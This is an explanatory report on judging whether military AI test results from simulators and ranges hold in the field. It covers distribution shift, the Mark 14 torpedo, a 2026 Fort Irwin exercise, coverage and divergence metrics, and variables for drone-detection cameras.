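# Transferring Military AI Test Results from Simulation and Laboratory to the Field

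## Why a test score may not hold in the field

A military AI system is a weapon, sensor or command tool in which some functions come from machine learning. Developers build these functions by fitting a model to many examples until its answers are right often enough, rather than by writing out the rules. A typical example is software that picks out armoured vehicles in a drone's video feed. Before a force relies on such a system, testers measure how well it works, usually as a number such as "finds 90% of vehicles". That number measures performance in the test environment, the conditions in the simulator, in the laboratory or on the range where testers collected it. Commanders need to know how well the system will work in the operational environment, the conditions it will meet on missions. The two environments always differ to some degree, and there are specific methods for judging whether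 the number still holds.

### Who tests, and where

The contractor that builds a model is the first to test it. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021), from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research centre, describes the weakness of such testing. The developer wants a model that works in the field, but also has a very strong motive to meet whatever criteria the evaluator has set. If the criterion is accuracy on a known set of images, a model that has memorised those images can outscore a better one. Brown, Curtis and Goodwin therefore want an independent evaluator to score the model on data the developer has never seen.

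Government testing in the United States has traditionally had two stages. Developmental testing checks whether the system, first in parts and then as a whole, meets its technical specifications and the contract. Operational testing checks whether representative troops can carry out a mission with it in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. In the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a committee advising the US Department of the Air Force (DAF) explains that a system usually moves to operational testing after passing developmental testing, and goes back to the engineers if it fails either. The committee says this sequence worked well for about 70 years but concludes that it fails for AI. Learned models need retraining and retesting as conditions change, and the committee is certain that fielded models will meet conditions absent from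 their training data.

Operational tests come closest to missions, but much of the evidence about a system comes from simulators and ranges. One reason is the expense of gathering and labelling real data across many environments, which Brown and colleagues note some programmes have considered prohibitive. Safety rules also keep live warheads and pilotless aircraft away from people. Secrecy limits testing too, since a force knows only part of what an adversary will bring and does not want to reveal its own capabilities. Finally, some conditions are too rare to test reliably in the field. A sandstorm that coincides with heavy jamming will probably not occur during test week, but a simulator can produce one on demand.

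With older machinery, engineers could often use known physics to predict performance in conditions they hadn't tested. Learned models make this harder. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists the reasons: a small change in the input can alter the output, the output depends in complicated ways on the training data, and some models are too complex and opaque to inspect. The configuration also changes quickly, so a test result may apply only to an earlier version of the software. In the department's view, these factors weaken testers' ability to generalise from particular tests.

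### Three forms of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the test and operational environments in how often conditions occur or how they relate to outcomes. Statisticians distinguish three forms, and the form determines whether an evaluator can correct the old result by calculation or has to test again.

**The mix of conditions changes** (covariate shift). In CBN's *Where Military Tech Meets 40 Below Zero*, a news report from Alaska, a sergeant who works on drones for the 11th Airborne Division says batteries last about 45 minutes in good conditions and a half, a third or even a quarter of that below freezing. Suppose a battery lasts 45 minutes in mild weather and 15 in frost. If nine test flights in ten took place in mild weather, the average is 0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 15 = 42 minutes. A unit that makes eight flights in ten in frost will average 0.2 × 45 + 0.8 × 15 = 21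 minutes, even though the same drone performs as it did in the test at each temperature.

The second calculation is an example of reweighting. The evaluator averages the results from the different conditions again, weighting each condition by how often it is expected in the field. This requires a separate result for frost, which exists here only because the testers flew the drone in frost and recorded which flights those were.

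**The share of real targets changes** (label shift). Suppose a recogniser flags 90% of military vehicles and, by mistake, 5% of civilian ones. On a test set of 1,000 vehicles, half of them military, it raises 450 correct alarms and 25 false ones, so about 95% of its alarms are right. On a road where only 10 in 1,000 vehicles are military, it flags 9 of those 10 and about 50 of the 990 civilian ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are right. An operator who had learned on the range to trust the alarms would be wrong about most of them. Reweighting can correct for this too, if the evaluator has a fair estimate of the new share and if the 90% and 5% rates don't change.

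**The link between conditions and outcome changes** (concept shift). During the US Army's July 2026 exercise at Fort Irwin, a scout platoon put sunshades over its Bradley fighting vehicles to thwart drones, an adaptation Russian and Ukrainian crews had made earlier, according to DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026). Suppose testers had tried a recogniser only on bare vehicles, recording range and light, and it found between 80% and 95% of them. At the same ranges and in the same light, it finds 60% of covered vehicles. Reweighting the original results cannot correct for this, because any weighted average of figures between 80% and 95% stays within that range, so the evaluator needs new tests.

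However, if the testers also test covered vehicles and record which ones were covered, they have separate measured results for covered and bare vehicles. A change in the share of vehicles with covers is then only a change of mix, which reweighting can handle.

An invariant variable is a measured condition for which the system performs the same in testing and in the field whenever the condition has the same value, even if some values occur more or less often in the field. Often it takes several variables together to achieve this. For a drone's endurance, battery temperature is a plausible candidate. The month is a poor one, because July is hotter in the Mojave Desert than on the Colorado plains. Test data alone cannot establish that a variable is invariant, because the claim is partly about a place where nobody has tested yet. Supporting it also requires engineering knowledge and at least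 some trials elsewhere.

### Transfer of skill and transfer of evidence

People who ask whether a result "transfers" may want to know whether the system does as well in the field as it did in the test (transfer of skill). Or they may want to know whether the test results correctly predict what the system will do in the field (transfer of evidence).

A system's skill can drop in the field even when the test evidence transfers. The drone's 42 minutes of flight do not hold in an Alaskan winter, but if the testers flew it in frost, they can forecast 21 minutes, which is roughly what the unit gets. Skill can also hold when the evidence does not transfer. A recogniser may work well in a theatre that no test resembled, but nobody had good grounds to rely on it beforehand.

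Much machine-learning research on transfer is about improving performance, for instance by adapting a model so that it loses less accuracy in new surroundings. The decision to field a system depends mainly on evidence of how it will perform there. A commander can plan around a battery that lasts only 15 minutes in frost, but will get into trouble if the plan assumes 42.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

Neither skill nor evidence transferred from testing to the field with the Mark 14, the US Navy's standard submarine torpedo in the Second World War. The torpedo contained no AI, which makes it easier to see why the transfer failed.

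The torpedo's Mark 6 exploder had a magnetic trigger, meant to set off the warhead beneath a ship's keel, where there was no armour. A steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and the trigger reacted to the distortion. But the Earth's field varies in strength and angle, so the same hull at the same distance produces different signals off Rhode Island and in the tropical Pacific. The Naval Torpedo Station at Newport, Rhode Island, developed the exploder in great secrecy. The exploder's only live-fire tests before the war were two shots at a target submarine in nearby Narragansett Bay in 1926. One torpedo passed underneath without exploding and the other worked.

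The designers did consider latitude, and at the urging of one of them, the cruiser *Indianapolis* fired a hundred trial shots within ten degrees of the equator and collected 7,000 readings. But those torpedoes carried instruments and a little gun cotton in place of a warhead, so the trials could not establish whether a production torpedo would sink a ship. In combat the trigger often fired too early, and submarine commanders reported explosions that did little or no damage. The causes included the different magnetic field and an unrealistically rigid sensitivity setting specified by the Bureau of Ordnance, which ran the programme.

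The torpedo also ran about ten feet too deep. Newport had tested it with an exercise head that was lighter than the real warhead, so that the expensive torpedo would float up for recovery. The instrument that checked the depth had its pressure port in the same wrong position as the torpedo's depth control, so both were off by the same amount and the check missed the error. In June 1942, after submarines had fired some 800 of these torpedoes in combat, Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had one fired through a net off Australia. The crew set it for 10 feet, and it cut the net at 25.

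The Mark 14 torpedo's back-up trigger, which fired on contact, worked at 30 knots but failed at the torpedo's speed of 46 knots. In 1943 the Navy dropped dummy warheads from a crane to imitate a straight-on hit, and the trigger failed in seven drops out of ten.

Each fault made the others harder to detect. Peacetime scorers counted a torpedo that ran under the target as a hit because they assumed the magnetic trigger would detonate it, so a few feet of extra depth did not seem to matter. The contact fault became clear only after Lockwood ordered the magnetic trigger switched off in July 1943. Corrected contact triggers reached the submarines that September, 21 months into the war.

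The link between conditions and outcome had changed, and the records left out the local magnetic field, the weight of the head and the speed at impact, which would have explained the change. Reweighting Newport's results could not have uncovered the faults, but more live shots could have. However, a torpedo cost about $10,000, and the Chief of Naval Operations prohibited a live warhead when he offered an old destroyer as a target. Newport also designed, built and tested the weapon, and no independent group checked its results.

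### Fort Irwin, July 2026

A more recent mismatch came to light during Project Convergence-Capstone 6, which the U.S. Army scheduled for 20 to 29 July at Fort Irwin in California's Mojave Desert (*Army announces Project Convergence-Capstone 6*, 2026). Nearly 10,000 troops from the United States and four allies tested more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations against a resident opposing regiment, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*. The main one was Next Generation Command and Control, a prototype network of radios, computers and partly AI-based applications for commanders.

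Heat caused the most trouble. 凤凰网's *奔向AI战争的美军，掉线了？* (2026), a Chinese retelling of a Wall Street Journal report, puts temperatures close to 43°C, while Hürriyet Daily News gives a peak of 50.5°C. Servers overheated, and batteries ran flat and would not recharge. Breaking Defense's *Wet tees on Starlink* (2026) reports that some Starlink satellite terminals carried less data as they heated up, until soldiers draped wet T-shirts over the antennas.

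The Bolt-M, a small attack drone from the defence company Anduril, overheated in a hot place. An Anduril spokesperson confirmed the overheating and said the company had previously tested the drone in both heat and cold, 凤凰网 reports. A sergeant who flew it told DefenseScoop that it got hotter the longer it stayed in the air looking for targets, which probably explains the overheating. If so, air temperature alone would not be an invariant variable, and a tester would also have to record at least the sunshine and the time spent hovering. This remains an inference because the published accounts do not give the temperatures or flight times of Anduril's earlier tests.

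Wind, terrain and jamming added to the problems. The same sergeant said that a gust could push the drone into a hillside and that it lost its signal behind a ridge. Scouts from another unit, who were used to the plains of Colorado, found the desert ridges higher and had to carry antennas uphill to regain contact. The opposing force's jammers interfered with the video feed until the soldiers flew higher.

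Some of the disappointing figures from the exercise reflect the conditions there rather than the equipment. Anduril lists the Bolt-M's range at more than 12 miles, and the sergeant had flown it less than half that far. But the soldiers shared the airspace with other aircraft, had short windows for flying, and chose to make many short flights rather than a few long ones. The manufacturers could not enter the training area. A spokesperson for Teledyne, which makes another of the drones, complained to DefenseScoop that the operators had received very little training and that it was hard to tell operator error from malfunction.

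Some things worked, including a water-cooled hybrid-electric drone that flew day and night. In DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), Army leaders called the exercise a success, and the acting chief of staff said that failures in the desert were welcome. That is a reasonable view, since the purpose of an experiment is to find failures before they happen in a war. However, the press accounts contain no failure rates, and in August the Army's test command had no results to share. The accounts also reveal little about whether the AI's test performance transferred to the field, since 凤凰网 describes soldiers flying drones without any AI assistance. They do establish that a recogniser's score depends on a charged battery, a cool processor and a working radio link, which a laboratory usually supplies without anyone recording them.

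### The order of work

To find such gaps before the troops do, an evaluator first describes the operational environment, including details such as the sun on the casing and the height of the ridges, and compares it with the conditions that the tests covered. The evaluator then chooses variables that could be used to transfer a result from one environment to the other. If results come from a simulator, the evaluator validates it against live trials before combining simulated and live results into one estimate. The evaluator uses that estimate to derive a bound, a level that performance in the field should not fall below, with a stated confidence and under stated assumptions. Somebody then has to decide whether the bound is good enough for the mission, and under what restrictions. After fielding, the unit monitors the system because the software, the enemy and the weather will keep changing.

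## Describing the operational environment and measuring how well the tests cover it

To judge whether a test result will hold on a mission, evaluators must describe the mission in the same terms as the test records. "A mountain valley in late autumn" is too vague for them to look up how many test runs took place under those conditions. They therefore break the description into factors, which are measurable conditions such as terrain or jamming, divide each factor into a few levels, and estimate how often each level will occur.

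### From a mission to a list of factors

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes how US government testers should build such a list. They start by breaking the mission down into what the force wants to achieve, who works with the system, and which friendly units and threats surround it. Then they list every input that could affect performance and every output worth measuring. They note what they cannot control or afford before drawing up a matrix of test runs. The department suggests ten inputs for weather alone, from humidity to sun angle, and more for terrain, bystanders and wildlife, enemy actions and friendly units.

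Suppose a brigade wants a drone to watch a valley road in November and flag armoured vehicles. A first list might look like this, with invented shares:

| Factor | Levels and expected share | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain | open 50%, forest 30%, village 20% | map of the route |
| Weather | clear 60%, rain 20%, fog 20% | weather records for the month |
| Light | day 40%, twilight 10%, night 50% | flying schedule |
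| Sensor angle | steep 70%, shallow 30% | planned height and route |
| Target | bare 30%, sunshade 50%, netting 20% | intelligence reports |
| Jamming | none 40%, weak 40%, strong 20% | intelligence reports |
| Operator load | one video feed 60%, several 40% | staffing plan |

Weather estimates can draw on decades of records. Estimates of enemy netting are less reliable because the enemy can put up more at short notice, so it is more honest to give a range, such as 10% to 60%, than a single figure.

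In its guidebook on AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense asks testers to check how often situations occur together. In the valley, 20% of flying hours are foggy and 50% are at night. If fog and night were unrelated, foggy nights would make up 10% of the hours. But if four-fifths of the fog comes at night, they make up 16%. A test set could match the overall shares of fog and night and still contain hardly any foggy nights.

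Measured coverage also depends on how each condition is divided into levels. If "warm" runs from 20°C to 50°C, a spring day and the heat at Fort Irwin count as the same condition. But if every degree has its own level, most levels will have no test runs. Boundaries between levels are most useful where performance changes, which testers may discover only during testing. The department wants them to find out whether performance declines gradually or fails suddenly near the edge of the tested conditions.

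The first list of factors comes from engineering judgement, and experiments can then show which ones matter. Lanus and Freeman describe one method in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*. The testers assemble a test set that contains every combination of interest. For each combination, they train a new model on data that leave it out, keeping the amount of data and everything else constant. Then they compare the model's performance on test images that contain the missing combination with its performance on those that don't.

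*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) applies the method to satellite images of aircraft. Image resolution, landscape type and time of day affected both recall (the share of real aircraft that the model finds) and precision (the share of its alarms that are right), while season affected only recall. The camera's tilt away from vertical affected neither, which might surprise a test planner. For precision, the p-value (the probability of seeing so large a difference by chance if the factor had no effect) was 0.0002 for landscape and 0.64 for tilt. For season and recall it was 0.04, which is weak evidence because the study tested five factors on several measures. The tilt result comes from satellite images, so sensor angle could still affect a model on a drone looking along a road at a shallow angle.

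### Combinatorial coverage and set difference

Even the short list for the valley allows 972 complete combinations of levels. The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations. European aviation guidance nevertheless requires developers to demonstrate complete coverage of the conditions for which they design an AI component. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) write in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* that this is difficult with existing methods when there are many factors.

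In combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, testers try to include every pair or triple of levels but leave most complete combinations untested. They do this because most software faults come from interactions among two, three or four components, as *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (Cody and Freeman, 2023) recounts. Twelve well-chosen runs can include all 154 pairs in the valley list. With a learned model, however, one run per pair reveals little about the failure rate, because the model may succeed on one image and fail on another that looks almost the same.

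Combinatorial coverage is the share of possible combinations that appear in a dataset. For combinations of t factors (t = 2 for pairs) and test data D, the formula is

CCₜ(D) = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|

where |Dₜ| is the number of different combinations in the test data and |Uₜ| is the number possible.

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, proposed a way to compare two datasets with each other. If M is data from the mission, the set difference coverage is

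SDCCₜ(M \ D) = |Mₜ \ Dₜ| / |Mₜ|

The backslash means "without", so this is the share of the mission's combinations that are missing from the tests. It is 0 if the tests include all of them and 1 if they include none.

A small example with three factors of two levels each can be worked by hand:

| Run | Ground | Sky | Jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | desert | clear | off |
| Test 2 | desert | overcast | off |
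| Test 3 | forest | clear | off |
| Test 4 | desert | clear | on |
| Mission A | forest | clear | off |
| Mission B | forest | overcast | off |
| Mission C | forest | overcast | on |

Two factors can be chosen in three ways, each with four pairs of levels, so 12 pairs are possible. The tests include nine of them, a coverage of 75%. The missing pairs are forest with overcast sky, forest with jamming, and overcast sky with jamming. Forest, overcast sky and jamming each appear in some test, so checking one factor at a time would have found no gap.

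The three missions contain seven different pairs, including all three that the tests lack. The set difference from mission to tests is therefore 3/7, or 43%. For triples it is 2/3, because only Mission A repeats a complete test run. Larger combinations always leave more gaps, so a coverage figure is hard to interpret without the value of t.

In the other direction, from tests to mission, the set difference is 5/9, or 56%. Five of the nine tested pairs never occur in the missions. Four involve desert, where no missions take place, and one is clear sky with jamming. The direction matters because a gap in the tests leaves the commander without evidence, while testing conditions that never occur only wastes money. A recogniser tested all over the world but used in one valley would have a large set difference from tests to mission and could still work well.

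An evaluator needs to compute the set difference twice, once with the training data as D and once with the test data. The first result points to conditions the model has not learned from, where it may fail, and the second to conditions in which nobody has measured its performance.

Either way, the count includes a combination however rarely it occurs. The set difference would still be 43% whether Mission A or Mission C made up 95% of the flights. With Mission A, only 5% of flights would meet an untested pair, but with Mission C the tests would be nearly worthless. Weighting each gap by its expected share of the mission would fix this. A similar problem arises in the test data, where one lucky run is enough for a pair to count as covered. The software tool DataEval is stricter and counts an image as covered only if enough others resemble it. The default is 20 similar images, and the documentation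 cites 20 to 50 as a minimum.

Coverage counts also include only the conditions that testers recorded. A count for the Mark 14 torpedo would have missed the gap in testing across different strengths of the Earth's magnetic field, because the test records left field strength out.

### Estimating transfer distance

Testers can also compare the environments using the sensor data themselves, such as images from the range and the first images from the theatre, without relying on a list of factors. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI-enabled systems, suggests measures of both kinds for judging whether a test is adequate, namely how similar datasets are and which combinations of features are present or absent. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), for which the department considered test procedures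 immature.

Transfer distance measures how far apart the data from two environments are. Cody, Adams and Beling (2021), in *Empirically Measuring Transfer Distance for System Design and Operation*, define it as any measure that takes the two probability distributions and returns a number. They are interested in it because such a distance is one term in a theoretical bound on error in a new environment.

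Images contain too many pixels to compare directly, so the evaluator first compresses them with an auto-encoder, a neural network that reduces each image to a short list of numbers from which it can roughly rebuild the picture. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which those numbers vary most. The evaluator keeps the first few, often two, so that each image becomes a point on a chart. The evaluator then fits a distribution to each cloud of points, typically a Gaussian mixture, which combines several bell-shaped distributions.

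Next comes the distance between the two distributions. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P, Q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of condition i in the two environments. Suppose a mission takes place 40% over open ground and 60% over forest, while the tests were 80% and 20%. The divergence of the mission from the tests is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38. In the other direction it is 0.33, so KL has a direction too. It is zero for identical distributions, never negative, and infinite if the mission includes a condition that the tests lack altogether. The Hellinger distance,

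H(P, Q) = √(½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

is the same in both directions and always lies between 0 and 1. Here it is 0.30.

Whether a distance of 0.30 is large depends on how much samples from a single environment differ by chance. To measure this, the evaluator splits the test data into several parts and computes the distance between each pair. If 95% of those distances are below 0.12, a mission sample at 0.30 probably comes from a different environment. The samples must be of similar size, since small ones give erratic distances. In a study of hydraulic machinery, Cody and colleagues needed at least 300 to 350 samples before the figures stabilized. A distance above such a threshold shows that the data differ, but the difference may not harm the system.

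### Detecting aircraft in Southern and Northern California

Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*, tried both approaches on one problem. The team, from three Virginia universities, trained a neural network on about 22,000 images of Southern California to tell whether an overhead image contained an aircraft. The network's "mission" was to classify about 10,000 images of Northern California. It was 93% accurate there, below the 98% the team wanted.

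For the coverage count, the team described each image by twelve colour statistics, such as average redness and variation in brightness, and sorted each statistic into three levels. They then counted how many different pairs of one colour level and one label ("plane" or "no plane") appeared in each set of images. There are 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 possible pairs. The Southern images contained 60 of them (83%) and the Northern images 67 (93%).

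Eight of the 67 Northern pairs were missing from the Southern images, a set difference of 12%. Only one of the 60 Southern pairs, or 2%, was missing from the Northern images. All eight missing Northern pairs involved aircraft, four in dark images and four in images with strongly varying colour or brightness. From these pairs, the team could see what kind of picture a network trained in the south had never seen, which is more useful than a percentage alone. The small difference in the other direction suggested that a network trained in the north should do well in the south, and Lanus and Freeman report that accuracy did not drop in that direction. Still, this is only one pair of regions, and two results that fit the theory could be luck.

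The team next used the set difference to choose extra training data. They looked at combinations of five factors, of which 18% in the Northern images were absent from the Southern ones, and picked out the 157 Northern images that contained them. Adding these to the training set increased it by less than 1%. The results were:

| Training data | Accuracy on Northern images |
|---|---|
| Southern images only | 93% |
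| Southern plus 157 random Northern images | 95% |
| Southern plus 157 selected Northern images | 97% |
| Southern, then fine-tuning on 80% of the Northern images | 98% |

Fine-tuning means training an existing network further on new data, in this case adjusting only its last convolutional layer (the last stage that extracts visual features). Fine-tuning reached the target accuracy of 98% but needed about 8,000 labelled images from the new region, which a force would rarely have before a mission. In its summary, the team lowers the target to 97%, and the 157 images were enough to meet it.

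The two-point advantage of selected over random images may come partly from an easier test, because the team took the added images out of the test set and the selected ones were probably harder than average. If the network with random additions made 500 errors on 10,000 images (95% accuracy), including all 157 of the selected images, removing those 157 would leave 343 errors on 9,843 images (96.5%). So up to 1.5 points of the advantage could come from the easier test. Scoring both networks on the same images would remove this effect.

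The distance figures are much weaker evidence. The team split the Southern images into parts, and the distances between those parts had a mean of −11.8 and a spread of 3.77. The distances from South to North had a mean of −12.1 and a spread of 4.39. A KL divergence cannot be negative, so these numbers must be on some other scale, which the team does not explain in the slides. Missed aircraft scored −11.08 and detected ones −8.70. The team takes this to mean that the missed aircraft lie farther away, so a more negative number apparently means a greater distance.

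On that reading, the Northern images are farther from the Southern ones than the Southern ones are from each other, but only by 0.3, with spreads of around 4. If both sets of distances are normally distributed with those spreads as standard deviations, a random South-to-North distance exceeds a random South-to-South one about 52% of the time. If the spreads are variances, this rises to 54%, so in either case an evaluator who relied on this comparison would do little better than chance.

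Cody and colleagues analyzed the California problem again in their 2021 paper, this time with positive divergences. Accuracy fell from nearly 98% on unseen Southern images to nearly 85% on Northern ones, a larger drop than in the slides. The mean divergence was 5.60 between samples from the South and 5.97 between South and North. The error rate rose about sevenfold while the mean divergence rose by 7%. Cody and colleagues call the difference in divergence small and the corresponding drop in accuracy slight, but elsewhere in the paper they describe the same drop as "significant enough to constitute failure".

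The distances did differ more between right and wrong answers. Northern aircraft that the network detected had a divergence of 0.94 from Southern aircraft, and those it missed had a divergence of 1.99. This difference helps explain the errors afterwards but cannot forecast them, because to calculate it an evaluator must already know which images contain aircraft and which of those the network missed.

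The same paper gives an example, a hydraulic actuator, in which a small distance was misleading. A classifier trained to tell a healthy actuator from a damaged one was right 98% of the time, but after technicians took the machine apart and rebuilt it, the classifier did little better than guessing. The Hellinger distance between sensor data from before and after the rebuild was 0.22 for the healthy machine but 0.54 for the damaged one. In service, nearly all the data come from healthy machines. The overall distance was 0.41 when faults were assumed to make up 60% of the data, and 0.22 when they were assumed to make up one in a thousand. Rarer faults made the old classifier look safer, although it was just as bad at recognising them. The same could happen with a vehicle recogniser if almost all of its first thousand images from a theatre show empty road.

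### Later tests of coverage as a predictor of error

For set difference coverage to be a useful warning, it should rise when accuracy falls. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) checked this with handwritten digits. They trained a network on upright digits, then rotated the test images by up to 90 degrees. They recorded four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and where an auto-encoder placed the image.

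| Rotation | Accuracy | Pairs in rotated images missing from training | Pairs in training missing from rotated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 25% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% |

An evaluator would naturally watch the third column, because it counts field conditions that are missing from the training data. It hardly changed between 15 and 90 degrees, even though accuracy fell sharply. Only the reverse measure, which counts training conditions missing from the field, rose as accuracy fell. Cody and colleagues take this as an answer to critics who had found no link between coverage and errors. But the reverse measure is also large whenever a mission is narrower than the training data, so it would raise many false alarms.

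The correlation also disappeared without one factor, the auto-encoder's placement, because rotating a digit barely changes the amount of ink or the closed loops. Even with all four factors, more than two-thirds of the images at 90 degrees contained no new pair, and the network classified only 21% of those correctly. Full coverage is therefore not evidence that a system will work if the factors are badly chosen.

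Within a given rotation, coverage predicted accuracy better. At 45 degrees, the network was right on 49% of the images whose pairs had all appeared in training and on 18% of the rest. The gap was 15 percentage points at 15 degrees and 12 at 90 degrees.

Choosing training data this way worked less well than it had in California. Fine-tuning the network only on images with new pairs did not improve its accuracy, and mixing such images into a random sample gave worse results than using the random sample alone. Choosing images from the same general region as the new pairs did help. The paper suggests that a handful of extreme cases may distort what the network has learned about ordinary ones.

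Cody and Freeman later tried six public datasets, on subjects from wine to breast cancer, with three types of classifier. They compared the coverage of correctly and incorrectly classified examples and found a difference in nearly every case, though its size varied greatly between datasets. Transforming the data first to move different classes farther apart increased the difference in 10 of 18 comparisons and reduced it in three, all on the rice grain data.

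That experiment has a weakness because it measured how many of the training combinations were missing from each group, and a smaller group will usually miss more. On the rice data, a classifier with 92% accuracy gets about 700 test grains right and 60 wrong. The 60 would contain fewer combinations than the 700 even if the errors were random. The difference also grew with accuracy, as one would expect if group size were part of the cause. Comparing groups of equal size would show how much of the effect remains.

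The evidence supports using coverage to find where in a mission a system may fail more strongly than it supports using coverage to forecast overall accuracy. This is useful to a tester with a limited number of live trials. For a model trained in the desert and needed in the Arctic, Lanus and colleagues suggest alerting a human to take over supervision when the system enters conditions its training data did not cover, or collecting data in those conditions and retraining. In the valley, the brigade could start by flying the drone on a few foggy nights.

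## Choosing variables that make results transferable

Coverage counts show whether a condition appears in the test data. To transfer a result to the field, an evaluator also needs conditions that are invariant, and many of the conditions that are easiest to record are not invariant. Cameras used to detect approaching drones are a good example because researchers have measured several of the candidate variables outdoors.

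### Distance, pixels and contrast

Sellers and users usually describe a drone-detection camera by its range, for instance "finds small drones at 2 km". In *Evaluation of the required optical resolution for deep learning-based long-range UAV detection*, Ojdanić, Paternoster and colleagues (2024) filmed a 29 cm wide drone through a telescope at distances from 500 to 2,500 m. Their neural network's mean average precision, which falls with both missed drones and false alarms, stayed above 90% out to 2,222 m against a clear background, but only out to 1,167 m against a complex one. A range measured under open sky could therefore be almost double the range at a site with trees behind the drone.

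The camera matters as well. The number of pixels across a target is roughly

n = W / (R × IFOV)

where W is the target's width, R its distance and IFOV the angle that one pixel covers (pixel size divided by focal length). Vujić, Radisavljević and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Theoretical and Experimental Pixel-on-Target Metrics for Early UAV Detection*, filmed a small drone with two cameras. At 900 m the formula gives 39 pixels for their visible-light camera and 20 for their infrared one, and they counted 37 and 18. So the same drone at the same distance was twice as wide in one image as in the other. The counts always fell short of the formula, once by 22%, which they put down to blur, the atmosphere and the difficulty of drawing a box around an irregular shape. It is safer to count pixels in the recorded image than to calculate them from distance.

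Engineers have predicted detection from the resolution on the target since 1958, when John Johnson devised the Johnson criteria. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) reports that later models added factors such as weather and scene content. The telescope trials show that resolution alone is not enough. Against a clear background, the drone had to be 7.5 times as wide as the smallest bar the telescope could resolve on a test chart, but against a complex background it had to be 31 times as wide.

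Contrast accounts for much of that gap. A common measure of contrast in infrared images is the signal-to-clutter ratio, which is the difference in brightness between a target and its surroundings divided by how much the brightness of the surroundings varies. The review *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) reports that detection becomes extremely difficult below a ratio of about 3.

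*What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) measured how often a network missed drones in different infrared scenes. It missed 12% of them over water and 68% in urban areas. But the type of scene is a rough substitute for contrast. Within the recordings labelled "mountain", the network found drones more reliably against the sky than against forested slopes. The network missed 65% of drones when their temperature was close to that of their surroundings, and 38% otherwise. These effects overlap, so the figures do not isolate each factor's influence.

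The network missed about 70% of drones that covered less than 8 × 8 pixels, 45% of those up to 16 × 16 and 34% of those up to 32 × 32, but 69% of the largest drones in the test. Lenhard and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few large drones, which made up at most 1% of the examples. Pixel count could still be invariant, since a drone of a given size in the image may be equally hard to find on the range and on a mission. But an evaluator cannot assume that a drone larger than those in the tests will be easier to find.

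Lenhard and colleagues also compared two infrared cameras that filmed the same flights at the same sites, but from different viewpoints. A network trained on the first camera's images scored a mean average precision of 0.46 on the second camera's images, while a network trained on the second camera's images scored 0.69. In one recording, the contrast changed abruptly, apparently because the camera adjusted it automatically, and at the same time the network lost a drone that remained visible. Testers should therefore measure contrast in the image the network receives, after the camera has processed it.

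*Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that image quality can be combined into one number. The study degraded satellite images of ships and tested three networks on them. Severe blur and severe noise together reduced performance more than either alone, and their relative importance depended on the network and the resolution. Moderate degradation sometimes had no clear effect. However, the study trained each network afresh for each level of quality, and only once, so some of the irregularities may be due to chance. A network already in service would not be retrained when the images get worse, so its performance could fall further.

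For a drone detector, then, pixels on target and contrast are better candidates than distance, as long as the camera and software stay the same. But they are harder to forecast, since a planner may know that drones will approach from 2 km away but not how many pixels they will cover. Distance is still useful as an input, because the planner can estimate the pixel count from the expected distances, the lens and the sizes of enemy drones.

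### Diagrams that mark the differences

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, provide a way to check such choices on paper. The evaluator draws a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Next, the evaluator adds a square marker with an arrow to every variable whose causes may differ between the two environments. They call the result a selection diagram. For a drone detector, its main arrows might be:

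- lens, distance and drone size → pixels → detection
- haze, background and temperature → contrast → detection

The squares point to the lens, the distance, the drone's size and the three conditions in the second line because all of these may differ on a mission. No square points directly to detection, which amounts to a strong claim that nothing else about the new place changes the chance of detection once pixels and contrast are known. The evaluator has to defend this claim with engineering knowledge.

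To find a suitable set of variables, the evaluator traces every path from a square to the outcome. The evaluator blocks a path by comparing only cases that have the same value of a variable along it. In this diagram, comparing cases with equal pixels and equal contrast blocks every path. Comparing cases at equal distance leaves the path from lens to pixels to detection open. Pearl and Bareinboim call a set that blocks every path S-admissible.

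Selecting cases by a common effect opens the paths that meet at that effect. Suppose a range saves recordings only if the detector found the drone or the weather was bad. The detector will then have found the drone in every saved recording from good weather, however poor the detector is.

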